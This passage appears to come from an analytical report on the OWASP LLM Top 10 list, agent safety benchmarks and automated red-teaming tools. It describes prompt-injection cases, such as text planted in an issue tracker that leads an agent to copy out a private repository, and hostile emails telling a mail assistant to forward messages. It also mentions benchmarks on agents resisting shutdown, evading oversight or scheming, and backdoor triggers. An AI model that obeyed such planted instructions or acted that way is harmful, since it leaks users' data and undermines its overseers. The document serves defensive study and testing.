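A decoy could be a copy of the mail assistant with invented messages and no real customers. Researchers could run one version with the usual defences and one without, then log every hostile email. If many attacks arrived and most failed on the defended version, OWASP's explanation would look much stronger. If almost none arrived, the defences would have little to stop. Decoys are better at catching attacks sent to everyone than attacks aimed at one bank, so a low count wouldn't rule out targeted attacks.

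Bug bounties, in which companies pay outsiders for reporting flaws, could show how many injections the public databases miss. But a company that doubles its payments may get more reports even if its product is no less secure, so a useful comparison would also record how long researchers worked on each successful injection.

Near misses may be the most informative cases. For example, an AI assistant might follow a hidden instruction to forward an email, but the mail service blocks the attempt because the assistant has read-only access. No public database would record this as a breach. If companies counted such cases, they could tell whether a defence stops the model from following hidden instructions or limits the damage when it does.

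That distinction helps explain some comments that seem to contradict OWASP. Invicti interprets the low count as a sign that the defences are working, while Wilson says prompt injection has become unavoidable and that attackers' techniques are improving faster than models' ability to detect them. Two months before the release, OWASP's Ariel Fogel called prompt injection an "unresolved problem" in the architecture of generative AI (Poireault, 2026, *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns*). All of them could be right if models are still easy to fool but companies have become better at limiting what a fooled model can do.

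Until somebody collects this evidence, the defence effect is a reasonable hypothesis that the incident data can't confirm. OWASP also has to apply it consistently, because explaining away some low counts and accepting others at face value can produce almost any ranking. For example, defences might equally explain a low count for improper output handling, since developers have decades of practice at checking text before passing it to a database or a browser.

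A better argument for keeping prompt injection first is that it can lead to many of the other risks. NTTデータ先端技術 notes that the 2026 entry has much more about agents. In one of OWASP's new examples, an attacker with few privileges plants text in an issue tracker, where programmers report bugs. A user's model reads the text and acts with that user's greater privileges, for instance by copying out a private code repository. This argument is about what an injection can lead to, so it doesn't depend on a high incident count.

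### Why misinformation came near the top of the record

Misinformation had the widest gap between vote and data, according to Invicti. Practitioners ranked it near the bottom, although it was near the top in the incident record. Invicti believes many teams still picture a person reading a chatbot's wrong answer, when the answer may now go straight into another program. In its example, a coding assistant reports a critical flaw that doesn't exist, and an engineer spends three hours looking for it.

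However, some voters may not regard misinformation as a security problem. Rich Harang, who has worked on LLM security for some years and contributed to the list's first version, took that view of the previous edition in *Thoughts on the 2025 OWASP Top 10 for LLMs release* (2025). He thought the content was fine but didn't belong in a list of security risks. A voter who agreed with him could rank misinformation last and still expect it to cause the most incidents.

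OWASP's choice of data also favours misinformation, because a database of AI harms will include wrong answers that no security team would log. If OWASP had used only vulnerability databases, the gap would probably have been narrower.

### What can a rank mean?

A risk can deserve a high rank because it happens often, because it does a lot of damage, or because companies have done too little about it. These criteria can produce different rankings. Suppose the bank expects its assistant to produce 100 harmful wrong answers a year, at £1,000 each, and two successful injection attacks, at £200,000 each. Wrong answers would rank first by frequency, but injection would cause four times the expected loss (£400,000 a year, against £100,000).

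The bank can't tell from either figure where to spend its next £50,000. It may already have an expensive defence against injection, and spending more on it would prevent only one attack in ten years, saving an average of £20,000 a year. A simple check on the assistant's answers might halve the errors and save £50,000 a year. In that case, the bank should fix the smaller risk first and keep paying for the defence that makes injection rare.

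OWASP ranks prompt injection by the harm that might occur if teams stopped defending against it, whereas an incident count measures the harm that still gets through existing defences. Both measures are useful, but a single ranking that uses the first for injection and the second for misinformation is hard to interpret.

Incident counts also depend on how many systems face a risk. Almost any application can give a wrong answer, but only some use the similarity search behind vector and embedding weaknesses. If one risk caused 300 incidents among 100,000 exposed applications and another caused 60 among 5,000, the rates would be three and 12 per thousand. The second risk would look minor in a raw count but be four times as likely to affect an exposed application.

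OWASP's diagram is more useful for setting priorities than its ranks. Eric explains that attacks move inward from the entry vectors to the impacts, and that defenders should work outward from the impacts. The bank would first decide which outcome would be worst, probably a leak of client messages, and then look for every route to it. Its priorities could differ from one product to the next.

### How category boundaries change the order

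The incident counts depend on where the boundaries between categories are drawn. Harang reviewed each entry in the 2025 edition and found that several overlapped, had misleading names or recommended measures against a different threat. He praised the entries on prompt injection and output handling and considered the list's existence "a net good". His review is one expert's opinion after a first reading, but many of his points are easy to check.

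For example, the 2025 entry on sensitive information disclosure recommended homomorphic encryption, a way of computing on data without decrypting it. Harang explains that this protects a user from whoever runs the model. It doesn't stop someone from extracting data by sending prompts and reading the replies, which was the threat in the entry.

Harang's criticism of OWASP's advice on data poisoning is more practical. OWASP recommended tracking versions of the training data but didn't mention restricting who can change it. Harang thinks that restriction should come first, because there is little point in cleaning data if someone can contaminate it again.

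The table compares his main points with the 2026 edition. The verdicts are a matter of judgment.

| Harang's point about the 2025 edition | The 2026 edition | Met? |
|---|---|---|
| "System prompt leakage" is misleading, because the real danger is relying on prompts to stay secret | New name and wider scope. OWASP tells developers to assume outsiders will find hidden context and to keep credentials out of it | Mostly, though the name still refers to exposure |
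| Injection through retrieved content matters more than injection by the user | Much more material on agents, including text planted in trusted channels | Partly |
| Excessive agency is really a failure to limit privileges | Same name, higher rank | No |
| Sensitive information disclosure muddles training data with data from users | Still covers leaks through outputs and from training data | No |
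| Data poisoning isn't distinct enough from supply chain, and needs access control | Still separate entries. The advice on poisoning centres on data governance, which could include access control | Unclear |
| Vector and embedding weaknesses could be split among three other entries | Still a separate entry with the same scope | No |
| Unbounded consumption mixes high bills with copying a model | Still covers both | No |
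| Misinformation doesn't belong in a security list | Up two places, and OWASP treats it as a failure of the whole system | No, OWASP went the other way |

OWASP may have had good reasons to disagree. Developers who build similarity search into a product may prefer one entry on it to advice scattered across three. OWASP also draws the four amplifiers in its diagram with dashed borders to show that each can play more than one role. For example, an attack can start with excessive agency when the attacker has already compromised a tool that the agent calls.

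But overlap between entries can change a ranking, even if it does no harm in a guide. Suppose the classifiers found 400 supply chain incidents and 350 data poisoning incidents. As separate entries, they might come fourth and fifth. If OWASP merged them, as Harang's criticism might suggest, the combined entry would have the same 750 incidents and could come second. Splitting vector and embedding weaknesses among three other entries would raise those entries' counts and free a place for a risk that just missed the list.

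## Does working from a list widen or narrow security work?

A team that works from OWASP's list will spend more time on some risks than on others, wherever OWASP draws the boundaries between them. The list could widen the team's work, because people remember risks they would otherwise have forgotten. The maker of the mail assistant might test hostile emails for months and only think to check the assistant's add-ons after someone reads the supply chain entry. But the list could also narrow the work, because money and attention go to risks that have a name and a score. The same maker might cancel a test of what the assistant does when it can't finish a job, because the bank's table has no row for that test.

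Working from a list can both widen and narrow security work, even within the same company. A startup with no security staff will probably gain more from a list than it loses, while an experienced red team might spend a week working through the list's entries instead of testing its own ideas. No study has measured AI security teams before and after they adopted a list, so the evidence comes from related work on benchmarks, code review, coding models and a British scheme for basic security.

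### A perfect score for refusing everything

The argument that a list narrows security work draws on Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops working well once people use it as a target. Suppose the maker of the mail assistant promises its engineers a bonus if none of the 200 hostile emails succeeds. The engineers make the assistant refuse any message containing the word "forward", and the failures drop from three to zero. An attacker who writes "send a copy" may still get through, and users can no longer get a summary of an ordinary request to forward an invoice. A drop in failures probably meant a safer assistant before the bonus, but it may now mean only that the engineers know the test.

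In *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents*, Li, Fung and colleagues (2026) examined 40 benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks for comparing AI systems. Of these, 24 measured only unsafe behaviour, so an agent that refused every request would get a perfect score. Another 12 reported the agent's usefulness separately, three combined safety and usefulness in one score, and one tested for excessive refusal.

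### What 40 benchmarks test

The benchmarks came out between April 2023 and March 2026, and all of them test what agents do when they can act, rather than only what they write. Li and colleagues recorded the main risks that each one targets:

| Risk | What it covers | Benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Multi-agent risk | Agents collude, leak data to one another or spread errors | 9 |
| Memory and state | Someone corrupts what the agent remembers, or the agent loses track of it | 7 |
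| Autonomy and control | The agent resists shutdown or evades oversight | 6 |
| Privacy | The agent exposes or mishandles personal data | 6 |
| Indirect prompt injection | Hostile instructions in content the agent reads | 5 |
| Tool misuse | A reasonable plan goes wrong when the agent carries it out | 5 |
| Direct misuse | The user asks for something harmful | 4 |
| Goal misalignment | The agent meets its target by breaking a rule | 4 |
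| Environment and ecosystem | Harm to physical surroundings or connected services | 3 |
| Robustness | Inconsistent behaviour, or small errors that grow | 0 |

The counts add up to 49 because some benchmarks have several main targets. Seven benchmarks touch on robustness, but none has it as a main target. This gap is strange because robustness includes whether an agent behaves equally safely when people word the same request differently, as the bank's clerks will every day.

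A high count can also hide gaps within a category. All nine multi-agent benchmarks limit the agents to a fixed set of tools, and none tests whether one agent's failure cascades through the others, although cascading failures have their own entry in OWASP's agentic list. Most of the memory benchmarks test deliberate attacks. None tests what happens when an agent runs out of space for a long conversation and its software replaces the older part with a summary. The summary could leave out a user's instruction to ask before deleting anything, and the mail assistant might then delete messages without asking, even though nobody had attacked it.

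Most of the benchmarks also test agents in limited environments. Li and colleagues classify 34 of the 40 as sandboxed, meaning the agent works in an isolated setting, often with invented tools. Four run real tools inside software containers, one uses live systems, and one uses a language model to emulate the tools. Sandboxes are cheap to run and keep mistakes away from real people, which is a strong argument for them after the incidents at Anthropic and OpenAI. But they may make agents look safer than they are. One benchmark with real tools found unsafe behaviour in 50% to 86% of its risky tasks, even when the prompts were harmless, while the one with emulated tools reported failures 23.9% of the time. The two used different tasks and models, so the environment may explain only part of the difference.

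Most of the 40 benchmarks test for threats from outside the agent. In 17, the danger comes from a harmful user or hostile content in the agent's surroundings, and in another nine from interactions between agents. Only six test for harmful tendencies within the agent, such as scheming or resisting shutdown. The other eight put the agent under pressure without any attacker, for instance by giving it a performance target that is easier to reach by breaking a rule. So about a third of the benchmarks (14 of 40) could catch failures like the false police tip, where nobody intended harm. The six on internal tendencies all date from 2025 or 2026, so researchers may already be correcting the imbalance.

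### Did published lists cause this pattern?

The study describes which tests exist, but doesn't investigate why researchers built them. Indirect prompt injection is part of the entry ranked first in every edition of OWASP's LLM list, so it should have had the most benchmarks if the ranks had guided researchers. It has five, while multi-agent risk has nine. Five of the seven memory benchmarks are from 2024 or 2025, and OWASP didn't give memory poisoning a ranked entry until December 2025. Researchers had a named entry for cascading failures but hadn't produced a benchmark by March 2026, though three months is very little time to build one.

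A simpler explanation is that researchers choose tests that are easy to build and score. In 28 of the 40 benchmarks, fixed rules decide whether the agent failed, for example by checking whether it called the attacker's tool. It is much harder to write a rule to detect whether an agent has slowly become careless over ten sessions.

The classification has its own weaknesses. The first author initially assigned the benchmarks to risks, and three AI models checked the assignments for mistakes. The models suggested no change to 99.1% of the entries, but Li and colleagues warn that this figure probably overstates the classification's reliability, because the models saw the existing assignments first.

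This is therefore good evidence that available tests cover a narrow range, but weak evidence that lists made them narrow. Whatever the cause, a security team's work could end up just as narrow, because a team that fills each row of its table with a ready-made benchmark will take on that benchmark's gaps.

### Twelve models in four different orders

Li and colleagues also ran twelve models on four of the benchmarks to see whether the benchmarks ranked them in a similar order. AgentHarm measures whether an agent carries out harmful requests. AgentDojo and InjecAgent both measure whether it obeys instructions hidden in content, and ODCV-Bench measures whether it breaks rules to meet a performance target. The models included GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, both since superseded.

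They measured the agreement with Kendall's W, which runs from 0 for no agreement to 1 for identical rankings. One of the twelve models couldn't complete AgentHarm, so they calculated W for the other eleven. To find it, rank the eleven models on each benchmark and add up each model's four ranks. If the benchmarks agreed completely, the safest model would have a total of 4 and the least safe a total of 44. If they disagreed as much as possible, every model would have a total of 24. W compares the actual spread of the totals with the largest possible spread:

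W = (sum of squared distances from 24) / 1,760

The full calculation, which also corrects for ties, gave W = 0.10 with p = 0.94, so unrelated rankings would agree at least this well 94% of the time. Four random rankings have an average W of 0.25, so the benchmarks agreed slightly less than expected by chance.

Grok 4.20 was the least safe model on AgentHarm and ODCV-Bench but the safest on AgentDojo. Claude Opus 4.6 broke the fewest rules on ODCV-Bench but followed every hidden instruction on AgentDojo.

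The four benchmarks cover three different risks, and there is no strong reason why a model that refuses to help criminals should also ignore hostile emails, so disagreement among the four is less serious than it looks. It is more worrying that the two injection benchmarks disagreed with each other. GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro all failed every time on AgentDojo and never on InjecAgent.

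However, InjecAgent hardly separated the models. Ten of the eleven had no failures, and the other, Grok 4.20, failed once in 50 cases, so the low value of W mostly reflects disagreement among the other three benchmarks. The perfect failure rates on AgentDojo are also somewhat suspect. Li and colleagues consider them genuine because the rankings were similar across most of AgentDojo's simulated workplaces, but a scoring error that affected every workplace could produce the same consistency.

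The check still somewhat supports the case for narrowing. If the maker of the mail assistant spent a year improving its AgentDojo score, the maker would have no reason to expect a better score on ODCV-Bench. These two benchmarks had the strongest relationship of any pair, and it was negative, though it wasn't statistically significant after Li and colleagues corrected for the number of comparisons.

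### A checklist or just a reminder?

The argument that lists widen security work depends on people finding more problems when a list tells them where to look. Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues (2022), in *Less is More*, tested this on 150 software developers. Each reviewed the same 160 lines of Java code, in which the researchers had hidden two flaws. The code wrote users' passwords and email addresses to an error log, and it protected passwords with MD5, an outdated method that attackers can break.

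One group of developers received no special instructions. Three other groups were told to look for security problems. Of these three, one got no checklist, one got a 22-item checklist adapted from OWASP's code review guide, and one got a seven-item version with only the items relevant to this code.

| Instructions | Developers | Found the log flaw | Found the MD5 flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33 | 3% | 21% |
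| Look for security problems | 41 | 46% | 61% |
| The same, with a 22-item checklist | 35 | 46% | 57% |
| The same, with a tailored 7-item checklist | 41 | 46% | 68% |

The simple instruction greatly improved detection, and neither checklist added a significant improvement. Developers with security instructions found 54% of the flaws, compared with 12% for those without, or about four and a half times as many. Braz and colleagues write that developers with instructions were eight times more likely to find a flaw, but that figure is an odds ratio.

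Both checklists had items that pointed to the two flaws, but about half the developers who had a checklist still missed the log flaw. This is some evidence against the idea that a list's details largely determine what developers find. However, the groups were too small to rule out a useful effect. For the log flaw, the results are compatible with the longer checklist cutting the odds of detection by more than half or nearly quadrupling them.

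The experiment also couldn't detect narrowing, because both flaws were on the checklists. The researchers would have needed to add a third flaw that the checklists didn't mention and see whether developers with a checklist missed it more often.

Braz and colleagues mention a more encouraging study by Smarjov, which looked at an OWASP checklist and HackerOne, a platform where outsiders report flaws. The outsiders were 2.92 times as likely to find a new vulnerability if the developers hadn't followed the checklist. But developers who fill in checklists may be more careful in other ways, and this figure doesn't separate the effect of the checklist from the effect of that care.

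### Giving a coding model its requirements

AI models now write much of the code those developers would once have written. A model can read a long list without getting bored, so a list may help it more than it helps a person. In *Applying Security by Design at the Point of Execution* (Farinha, 2026), a coding agent wrote Python code for 59 benchmark tasks, once with no security requirements and once with requirements that software had selected for the task. The software matched words in the task with entries in a security manual. It supplied no code examples and had no access to the benchmark's tests.

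With the requirements, the share of tasks that passed every security test rose from 44.1% to 78.0%. Of the 59 tasks, 23 went from failing to passing and three from passing to failing. The 95% confidence interval for the improvement is about 19 to 48 percentage points, so the effect is unlikely to be due to chance, but its size is uncertain.

The study's main measure was the share of tasks that passed all the security tests and all the functional tests, which check whether the program works. The number of such tasks rose from 12 to 18, which wasn't statistically significant (p = 0.109). The number that passed all the functional tests fell from 25 to 20.

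Some of that loss comes from the tests rather than the code. In Farinha's second benchmark, the model built complete web applications, which were then attacked. One application built with the security requirements accepted only passwords of at least eight characters, so it failed when the test tried to log in with "pass1". But other failures were real mistakes in the code, including a validator that rejected every valid input.

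On this second benchmark, the share of working applications that resisted every attack rose from 65% without the requirements to 86% with them. But the number of working applications fell from 26 to 21 out of 28, so the percentages describe different sets of programs. The number that both worked and resisted every attack rose only from 17 to 18.

The study includes evidence of both widening and narrowing. Given the requirements, the model added protections that no test rewarded, such as limits on how fast or how much a user could use the application. These limits appeared in 16 of the 28 files written with the requirements and in none written without them. Farinha checked only that the protections were present, not that they worked. In another application, none of the 41 requirements mentioned that a specially written input could make a text search run almost forever. The model left that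 flaw in, but it also did so without the requirements, so the list didn't cause the flaw. The flaw was fixed when a prompt named the weakness.

Pedro Farinha wrote the manual and built the software that selects from it, and no outside experts have reviewed the manual's content. The study used one model per experiment and one attempt per task, and a language model judged the Python results. In the code-review experiment, developers improved greatly after a simple instruction to think about security. The second benchmark includes a similar general reminder, but Farinha didn't use it, so some of the study's improvement might have come from mentioning security at all rather than from choosing the right requirements.

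### Cyber Essentials and the insurance claims

Cyber Essentials, a UK government certification scheme launched in 2014, is an example of a short list that many organisations have to follow. Its five groups of controls cover firewalls, secure settings, user access, malware protection and prompt updates. An organisation assesses itself, a board member or equivalent signs the answers, and a certification body reviews them. A higher level, Cyber Essentials Plus, adds independent testing. Suppliers need a certificate for some government contracts.

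Cyber Essentials covers ordinary computer security, and it lists controls rather than risks. A certifier can check whether a company installed an update within 14 days, but there is no such simple test for "prompt injection". Evidence from the scheme therefore applies best to the parts of an AI list that resemble its controls, such as permissions and third-party software.

The government-commissioned *Cyber Essentials Scheme Impact Evaluation* (Pye Tait Consulting, 2024) cites two earlier studies of the controls. In one, the controls would have dealt with 99% of 200 vulnerabilities that attackers could reach over the internet. In the other, which covered 20 small and medium-sized businesses, they dealt fully with 69% of the vulnerabilities and partly with another 29%. These are good results for five groups of controls, but they show what the controls can do when a company applies them, and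 a certificate doesn't guarantee that the company does.

The most striking evidence comes from insurance. Pye Tait Consulting reports that certified organisations made 80% fewer claims in 2022 than uncertified ones with the same policy. IASME's *Cyber Essentials and Cyber Advisor Executive Summary 2023/2024* later put the figure at 92%. IASME runs the scheme, so it has an interest in a high number.

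Comparing holders of the same insurance policy is sensible, because its terms can't explain the difference in claims. But organisations got certified by choice or because their customers required it, so the certified ones may already have been more careful. Suppose that 10,000 uncertified organisations made 100 claims and 10,000 certified ones made 20. Certification appears to prevent 80% of claims. If the certified organisations would have made only 40 claims without the scheme, it actually prevented 50%, which is still a very good result for five groups of controls.

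There are good reasons to expect such a difference. Just over 31,000 organisations held a certificate in February 2024, fewer than 1% of those eligible, according to The Record's *Trickle-down cyber economics*. In the government's evaluation, certified organisations rated how far they would have used each group of controls without the scheme, and the averages were between 8.4 and 9.2 out of 10. If those answers were accurate, the scheme would have changed very little. Pye Tait Consulting suspects that organisations overestimated what they would have done alone, and some interviewees said certification had revealed weaknesses they hadn't known about.

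Self-selection may be weaker than it looks, because many organisations sought certification for reasons other than concern about security. The most common was a contractual requirement, which 35% gave as their main reason, while only 16% mainly wanted to improve their security. Government suppliers may also attract more attacks than other companies, which would make the scheme look less effective than it is. Insurance claims are also an imperfect measure, because an organisation may not notice an attack or may claim on a different policy.

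A before-and-after study would help with some of these problems. Pye Tait Consulting considered surveying organisations before certification and again at least a year later, but compared certified and uncertified organisations instead, partly because it was quicker. The wealth manager St James's Place comes closer to a before-and-after result. It requires all the partner firms in its network to have Cyber Essentials Plus, and according to IASME it reports about 80% fewer incidents. The partners couldn't opt out, so self-selection is less of a concern. But this is the company's own figure, and without similar firms for comparison, nobody can tell how much incidents would have fallen anyway.

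The evaluation also asked whether organisations had gone beyond the five groups of controls, and 76% said they had, most commonly by adopting ISO 27001. Micro organisations, with fewer than ten staff, were less likely to have done so (63%) than large ones (85%). One large company told interviewers that the scheme had drawn its attention to 500 or 600 machines nearing the end of their supported life, which nobody would otherwise have been watching. But two organisations described the self-assessment as mostly a box-ticking exercise for winning contracts.

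The 76% figure is evidence against the idea that a short compulsory list usually brings security work to a halt. It doesn't show that the scheme caused the extra work, since organisations that care about security would do more of everything.

### When a list widens the work

The evidence suggests that a list is more likely to widen a team's work when someone picks the items that fit the task, a named person is responsible for the result, and the team can add risks that aren't on the list. No study has tested the three conditions together, and some have stronger support than others.

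Selection has the most direct evidence, from the coding experiment, although the tailored checklist for developers brought no significant gain. For the mail assistant, selection would mean turning "excessive agency" into a few questions, such as whether the assistant can send, delete or forward a message, and what it does when it can't. Whoever selects needs to know the product well, to avoid leaving out a requirement it needs.

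A named owner matters because people tend to assume that security is somebody else's job. In the code-review experiment, three developers who weren't given security instructions said that finding the MD5 flaw wasn't their responsibility, and one of them expected a separate security assessment. Cyber Essentials addresses this by asking for a board-level signature. A signature can become a formality, so the owner should have the authority to delay a release.

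A team that is free to add risks is protected from the list's gaps, but only if it also has the time and money to investigate them. If it spends its whole budget on ten listed risks, it can't investigate an eleventh. The mail assistant's maker could reserve a fifth of its testing hours for failures that don't fit any listed risk, and tell the bank what it found. The right share is a guess. A company with no basic protections should probably start with the list.

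An experiment could test whether a list widens or narrows security work. Researchers could recruit 40 AI security teams, give half of them a list, and give the rest the same list six months later. Before the second group got the list, all the teams would test a product with ten planted flaws that the list names and ten that it doesn't. If the teams with the list found more of the listed flaws than the other teams did, and just as many of the unlisted ones, the list would have widened their work. If they found more of the listed flaws but fewer of the unlisted ones, the researchers could measure both how much the list helped as a reminder and how much it narrowed the work.

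## What does a passed test mapped to a list category show?

Even a team that uses a list well may report its results to the bank as only a green cell in the row for prompt injection. When the bank asks what the cell means, the maker of the mail assistant replies that it ran an automated red-teaming tool with the tool's OWASP preset, sent 300 hostile messages and had no failures. How much the bank can learn from this depends on how the tool turns the name of a risk into tests and decides what counts as a pass.

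### From a category to a green cell

Automated red-teaming tools typically use one AI model to attack another. NVISO's *An introduction to automated LLM red teaming* (2026) describes a process with three models. An attacking model writes a hostile prompt suited to the application. The tool sends the prompt to the target model and records the reply, and a grader model decides whether the attack worked.

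Promptfoo, an open-source tool, generates attacks with plugins, each of which writes hostile inputs aimed at one kind of weakness. Promptfoo's *Red Team Plugins* lists 157 of them. A "strategy" then wraps those inputs in a particular pattern of attack, as Promptfoo's *Getting started* explains. Customers can choose plugins one at a time or select a preset named after a framework, such as the OWASP LLM list, MITRE ATLAS, ISO/IEC 42001 or the EU AI Act. *The LLM Red Teaming Framework*, from the rival tool DeepTeam, also advertises automatic mappings from OWASP, NIST and ATLAS categories to attacks.

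The table follows the mail assistant through the process.

| Step | What happens | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Category | The maker selects prompt injection | The tool uses an older edition of the list |
| Attack generator | The tool runs the plugins assigned to that category | The plugins test something else |
| Inputs | The tool sends 300 hostile messages | They arrive through the chat window, but real attackers would use email |
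| Grader | A model reads each reply | It can't see whether the assistant sent any mail |
| Pass rate | The tool counts the passes | Attacks that ended in an error drop out of the count |
| Cell | The row turns green above a certain score | Somebody chose that score |

Customers are least likely to notice a problem with the mapping, because the tool's maker chose it long before the test. Promptfoo's guide to the OWASP list acknowledges that the tool can't directly prevent training data poisoning but can help detect its effects. Promptfoo's preset for the data and model poisoning category runs tests for harmful content, invented facts and "overreliance", which means accepting a user's false assumption. The last two tests also make up the entire misinformation preset, and the excessive agency preset includes the overreliance test too.

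Rarely inventing facts could therefore help a model pass the poisoning category, even if nobody has checked its training data. If an attacker had trained the model to misbehave only when it read a secret phrase, these tests would almost certainly miss that behavior.

The guide also still presents the 2025 edition as current, and DeepTeam names the same edition, so a buyer with the 2026 list could misread a cell marked LLM06.

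Even when the category is right, the test inputs can miss the real danger. To test for instructions hidden in outside content, a Promptfoo user has to specify which part of the prompt contains untrusted data. If the maker of the mail assistant specifies the subject line but forgets the body of the email, a passed test covers only subject lines. Other tests can't fail, so running them and counting the results raises the pass rate. For example, Promptfoo warns that access control tests don't apply to an application with only one kind of user.

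The grader is also a language model, GPT-5 by default, and it wrongly passes some replies and wrongly fails others. Promptfoo's *Preventing False Positives* says the grader's accuracy depends on how thoroughly the customer describes what the application should do. If the description is only "a mail assistant for employees", the grader isn't told that the assistant must never forward client messages outside the bank, and it might pass a reply that reports doing so. Users can change a result in either direction, which they need to do to correct such mistakes, but a buyer should ask for a record of each change and the reason for it.

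Some tools use simpler graders, such as word lists. garak is an open-source scanner for language models, and its *Reading the results* walks through a July 2023 scan of GPT-2, which was old even then. The tool collected 20 outputs and searched them for offensive words. One word list found no matches, so the model passed with 20 out of 20. Another list found matches in three of the same outputs, so the model failed. A report with only the first list would have shown a clean result. garak's *Detector Quality Metrics* calls for checking each detector, such as a word list, against outputs that people have already labelled.

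The colour given to each score then depends on a threshold. In the agent toolkit Strands Agents, the grader gives each attack a score from 0 to 1, and by default a score of 0.3 or more counts as a breach. The sample report in the documentation has six attacks, and four are breaches, including one that scored exactly 0.30. If the threshold were 0.35, there would be three breaches, and one of the three test cases would change from a breach to a pass even though the agent's replies were identical.

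Tools also differ in what they count. Palo Alto Networks' *AI Red Teaming using Attack Library Report* explains that the company's tool excludes attacks that end in an error. This is reasonable, because a timeout gives no information about the target's defences. But if the assistant timed out on the 60 longest of the 300 hostile emails, the report could show a perfect score even though none of the tests with those emails had finished.

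A score can also depend on how other models did. garak compares its target with a group of recent models, and garak's *Calibration* notes that a model with a low absolute score can still get a great relative score if the other models also did badly. garak reports both scores. When it combines grades, it takes the worst one, which makes a serious failure harder to hide among good results.

### When a category counts as represented

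Research papers use mappings too, and the careful ones define what a tick means. *On the Effectiveness of Kernel-Level Evidence for Agent Security* (King, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether operating-system records help detect attacks that an AI agent's own transcript doesn't reveal. The researchers recorded 4,047 sessions of an agent working with tools, and many of the sessions included attacks. They mapped the attacks to 25 OWASP categories, ten from the 2025 LLM list and 15 from OWASP's earlier taxonomy of threats to agents.

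In their abstract, King and colleagues report coverage of 14 of the 25 categories. Their appendix counts three of these as partly covered and the other 11 as "represented", meaning that at least one of their attacks falls under the category. They don't claim to have tried every variant that OWASP describes. Coverage is 56% with the partial matches and 44% without them, and neither figure measures how thoroughly they tested each category.

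Excessive agency, for example, is represented by one kind of attack, in which the agent runs a command that an attacker has slipped into its input. The same kind of attack also counts towards prompt injection, tool misuse and unexpected code execution, making four of the 25 categories. It is a serious attack, but the bank would learn nothing from it about an assistant that can't run commands but might send mail to the wrong person.

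The study could reasonably omit categories because it needed varied attacks rather than complete coverage. King and colleagues also explain why they left categories out. For instance, they recorded agents at work, so they couldn't observe an attack on a model's training. Suppliers who present a table of passed tests rarely give such an explanation.

Testing every variant is usually impossible. An attacker could put an instruction for the mail assistant in an email's subject, body, attachment, signature or quoted history. The text could be plain, encoded or invisible to the user, written in any of ten common languages, and could ask the assistant to forward, delete, misreport or reply to a message. That makes 600 combinations (5 × 3 × 10 × 4), even without varying the wording, yet a test of just one is enough to tick the category on the list.

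### One leak, three test conditions

The Eticas example of leaked email addresses shows how much a result can depend on the difficulty of the test. The figures are old benchmark results for GPT-4-0314, and Eticas used them to illustrate its method, not to audit a product. They don't measure how often current models leak data.

The tests differed in how many examples of such a disclosure the prompt contained.

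| Examples in the prompt | Addresses disclosed | Eticas severity, out of 5 | Cell, if this were the only test |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 1 | Green |
| One | 51% | 4 | Red |
| Three | 84% | 5 | Red |

Two of the seven frameworks that Galdon Clavell and colleagues link to this risk, the MIT AI Risk Repository and IBM's atlas, are catalogues and can't require anything, so they overstate when they write that all seven require control of it. But the mapping still copies any weakness in the test into all seven tables. A company that ran only the easiest test could put a green cell in each table. If it then ran the test with three examples, it would have to change all seven cells to red, even though the model hadn't changed.

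An average would hide the pattern too. The three rates average 45%, which suggests that the model leaks about half the time, but it resisted the simplest attack completely and leaked after a single example. Eticas grades by the worst result for this reason. It also marks the failure as "systemic" because at least two of the tests reached a severity of 3.

Eticas also calculates the rate separately for each type of personal data. If an assistant was tested 100 times on each of ten types, and leaked passwords in 30 trials but never leaked anything else, the pooled rate would be 3% even though the rate for passwords was 30%.

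Grading by the worst result also has a problem, because a determined enough tester can probably make any system fail. An E means little unless the tester reports what they had to do to get it and whether a real attacker could do the same. The hardest of these tests would be fair for the mail assistant, since anyone who can send it a long email can include three examples. It would be much less relevant to a service whose users can only choose from a menu.

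### What 300 clean tests can rule out

The maker's 300 clean tests sound like a lot. But suppose the mail assistant actually obeys one hostile email in every 200, and that each attempt is independent of the others. The chance of 300 passes in a row is:

(199/200)³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.22

So an assistant with this flaw would get a clean report 22% of the time. Now suppose an attacker sends 1,000 hostile emails. The chance that at least one works is:

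1 − (199/200)¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.99

Sending email costs almost nothing, so an attacker can easily make 1,000 attempts. One success may be enough to leak a client's messages, so the maker has to stop every attempt.

If every test passes, dividing three by the number of tests gives roughly the highest failure rate that is still plausible at 95% confidence. For 300 clean tests, that limit is about 1%, and the maker would need about 600 to lower it to 0.5%. The exact calculation is better for small samples. It shows that 20 clean tests, as in the garak example, are compatible with a failure rate of up to 14%.

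garak's *Reporting* describes confidence intervals that the tool adds by default when a result has at least 30 outputs. They account for the luck of the sample. They also account for the grader's mistakes if somebody has measured its accuracy, but otherwise garak assumes that the grader is perfect. A narrow interval around 0% is therefore not very reassuring if the grader often misses successful attacks.

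The usual success rate also understates the danger from a persistent attacker. In an example from garak's documentation, five prompts are each tried five times, and each succeeds once. The pooled success rate is only 20%, even though every prompt worked. garak therefore also reports the chance that at least one of a given number of attempts succeeds. For two attempts at one of these prompts, the chance that both fail is 4/5 × 3/4, or 60%, so the attacker has a 40% chance of success. For five attempts, the chance is 100%.

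The relevant figure depends on the product. A user who can press "try again" gets many attempts at the same prompt, but someone who emails a bank employee once gets only one, unless the employee's AI assistant reads the message again.

Success rates from different reports are also hard to compare. Promptfoo's *Types of LLM vulnerabilities* says that they depend heavily on the number of attempts, the prompts and the grader. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies* (Srivastava, Janardhan and Jauhari, 2026) adds that a rate describes one session and may not be reproducible, so it suggests repeating the whole run several times. It also recommends using prompts that fit the application. If a banking assistant resists 300 questions about explosives, that shows little about whether it handles payments securely.

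Assuming that the tests are independent favors the maker. Attack generators often produce many versions of one idea, and an assistant that resists one version will probably resist the others. If the 300 emails were 30 variations on each of ten ideas, they might provide little more evidence than ten independent tests, and passing ten independent tests is compatible with a failure rate of up to 26%. Repetition may not help an attacker either, since 1,000 copies of an ineffective email may all fail.

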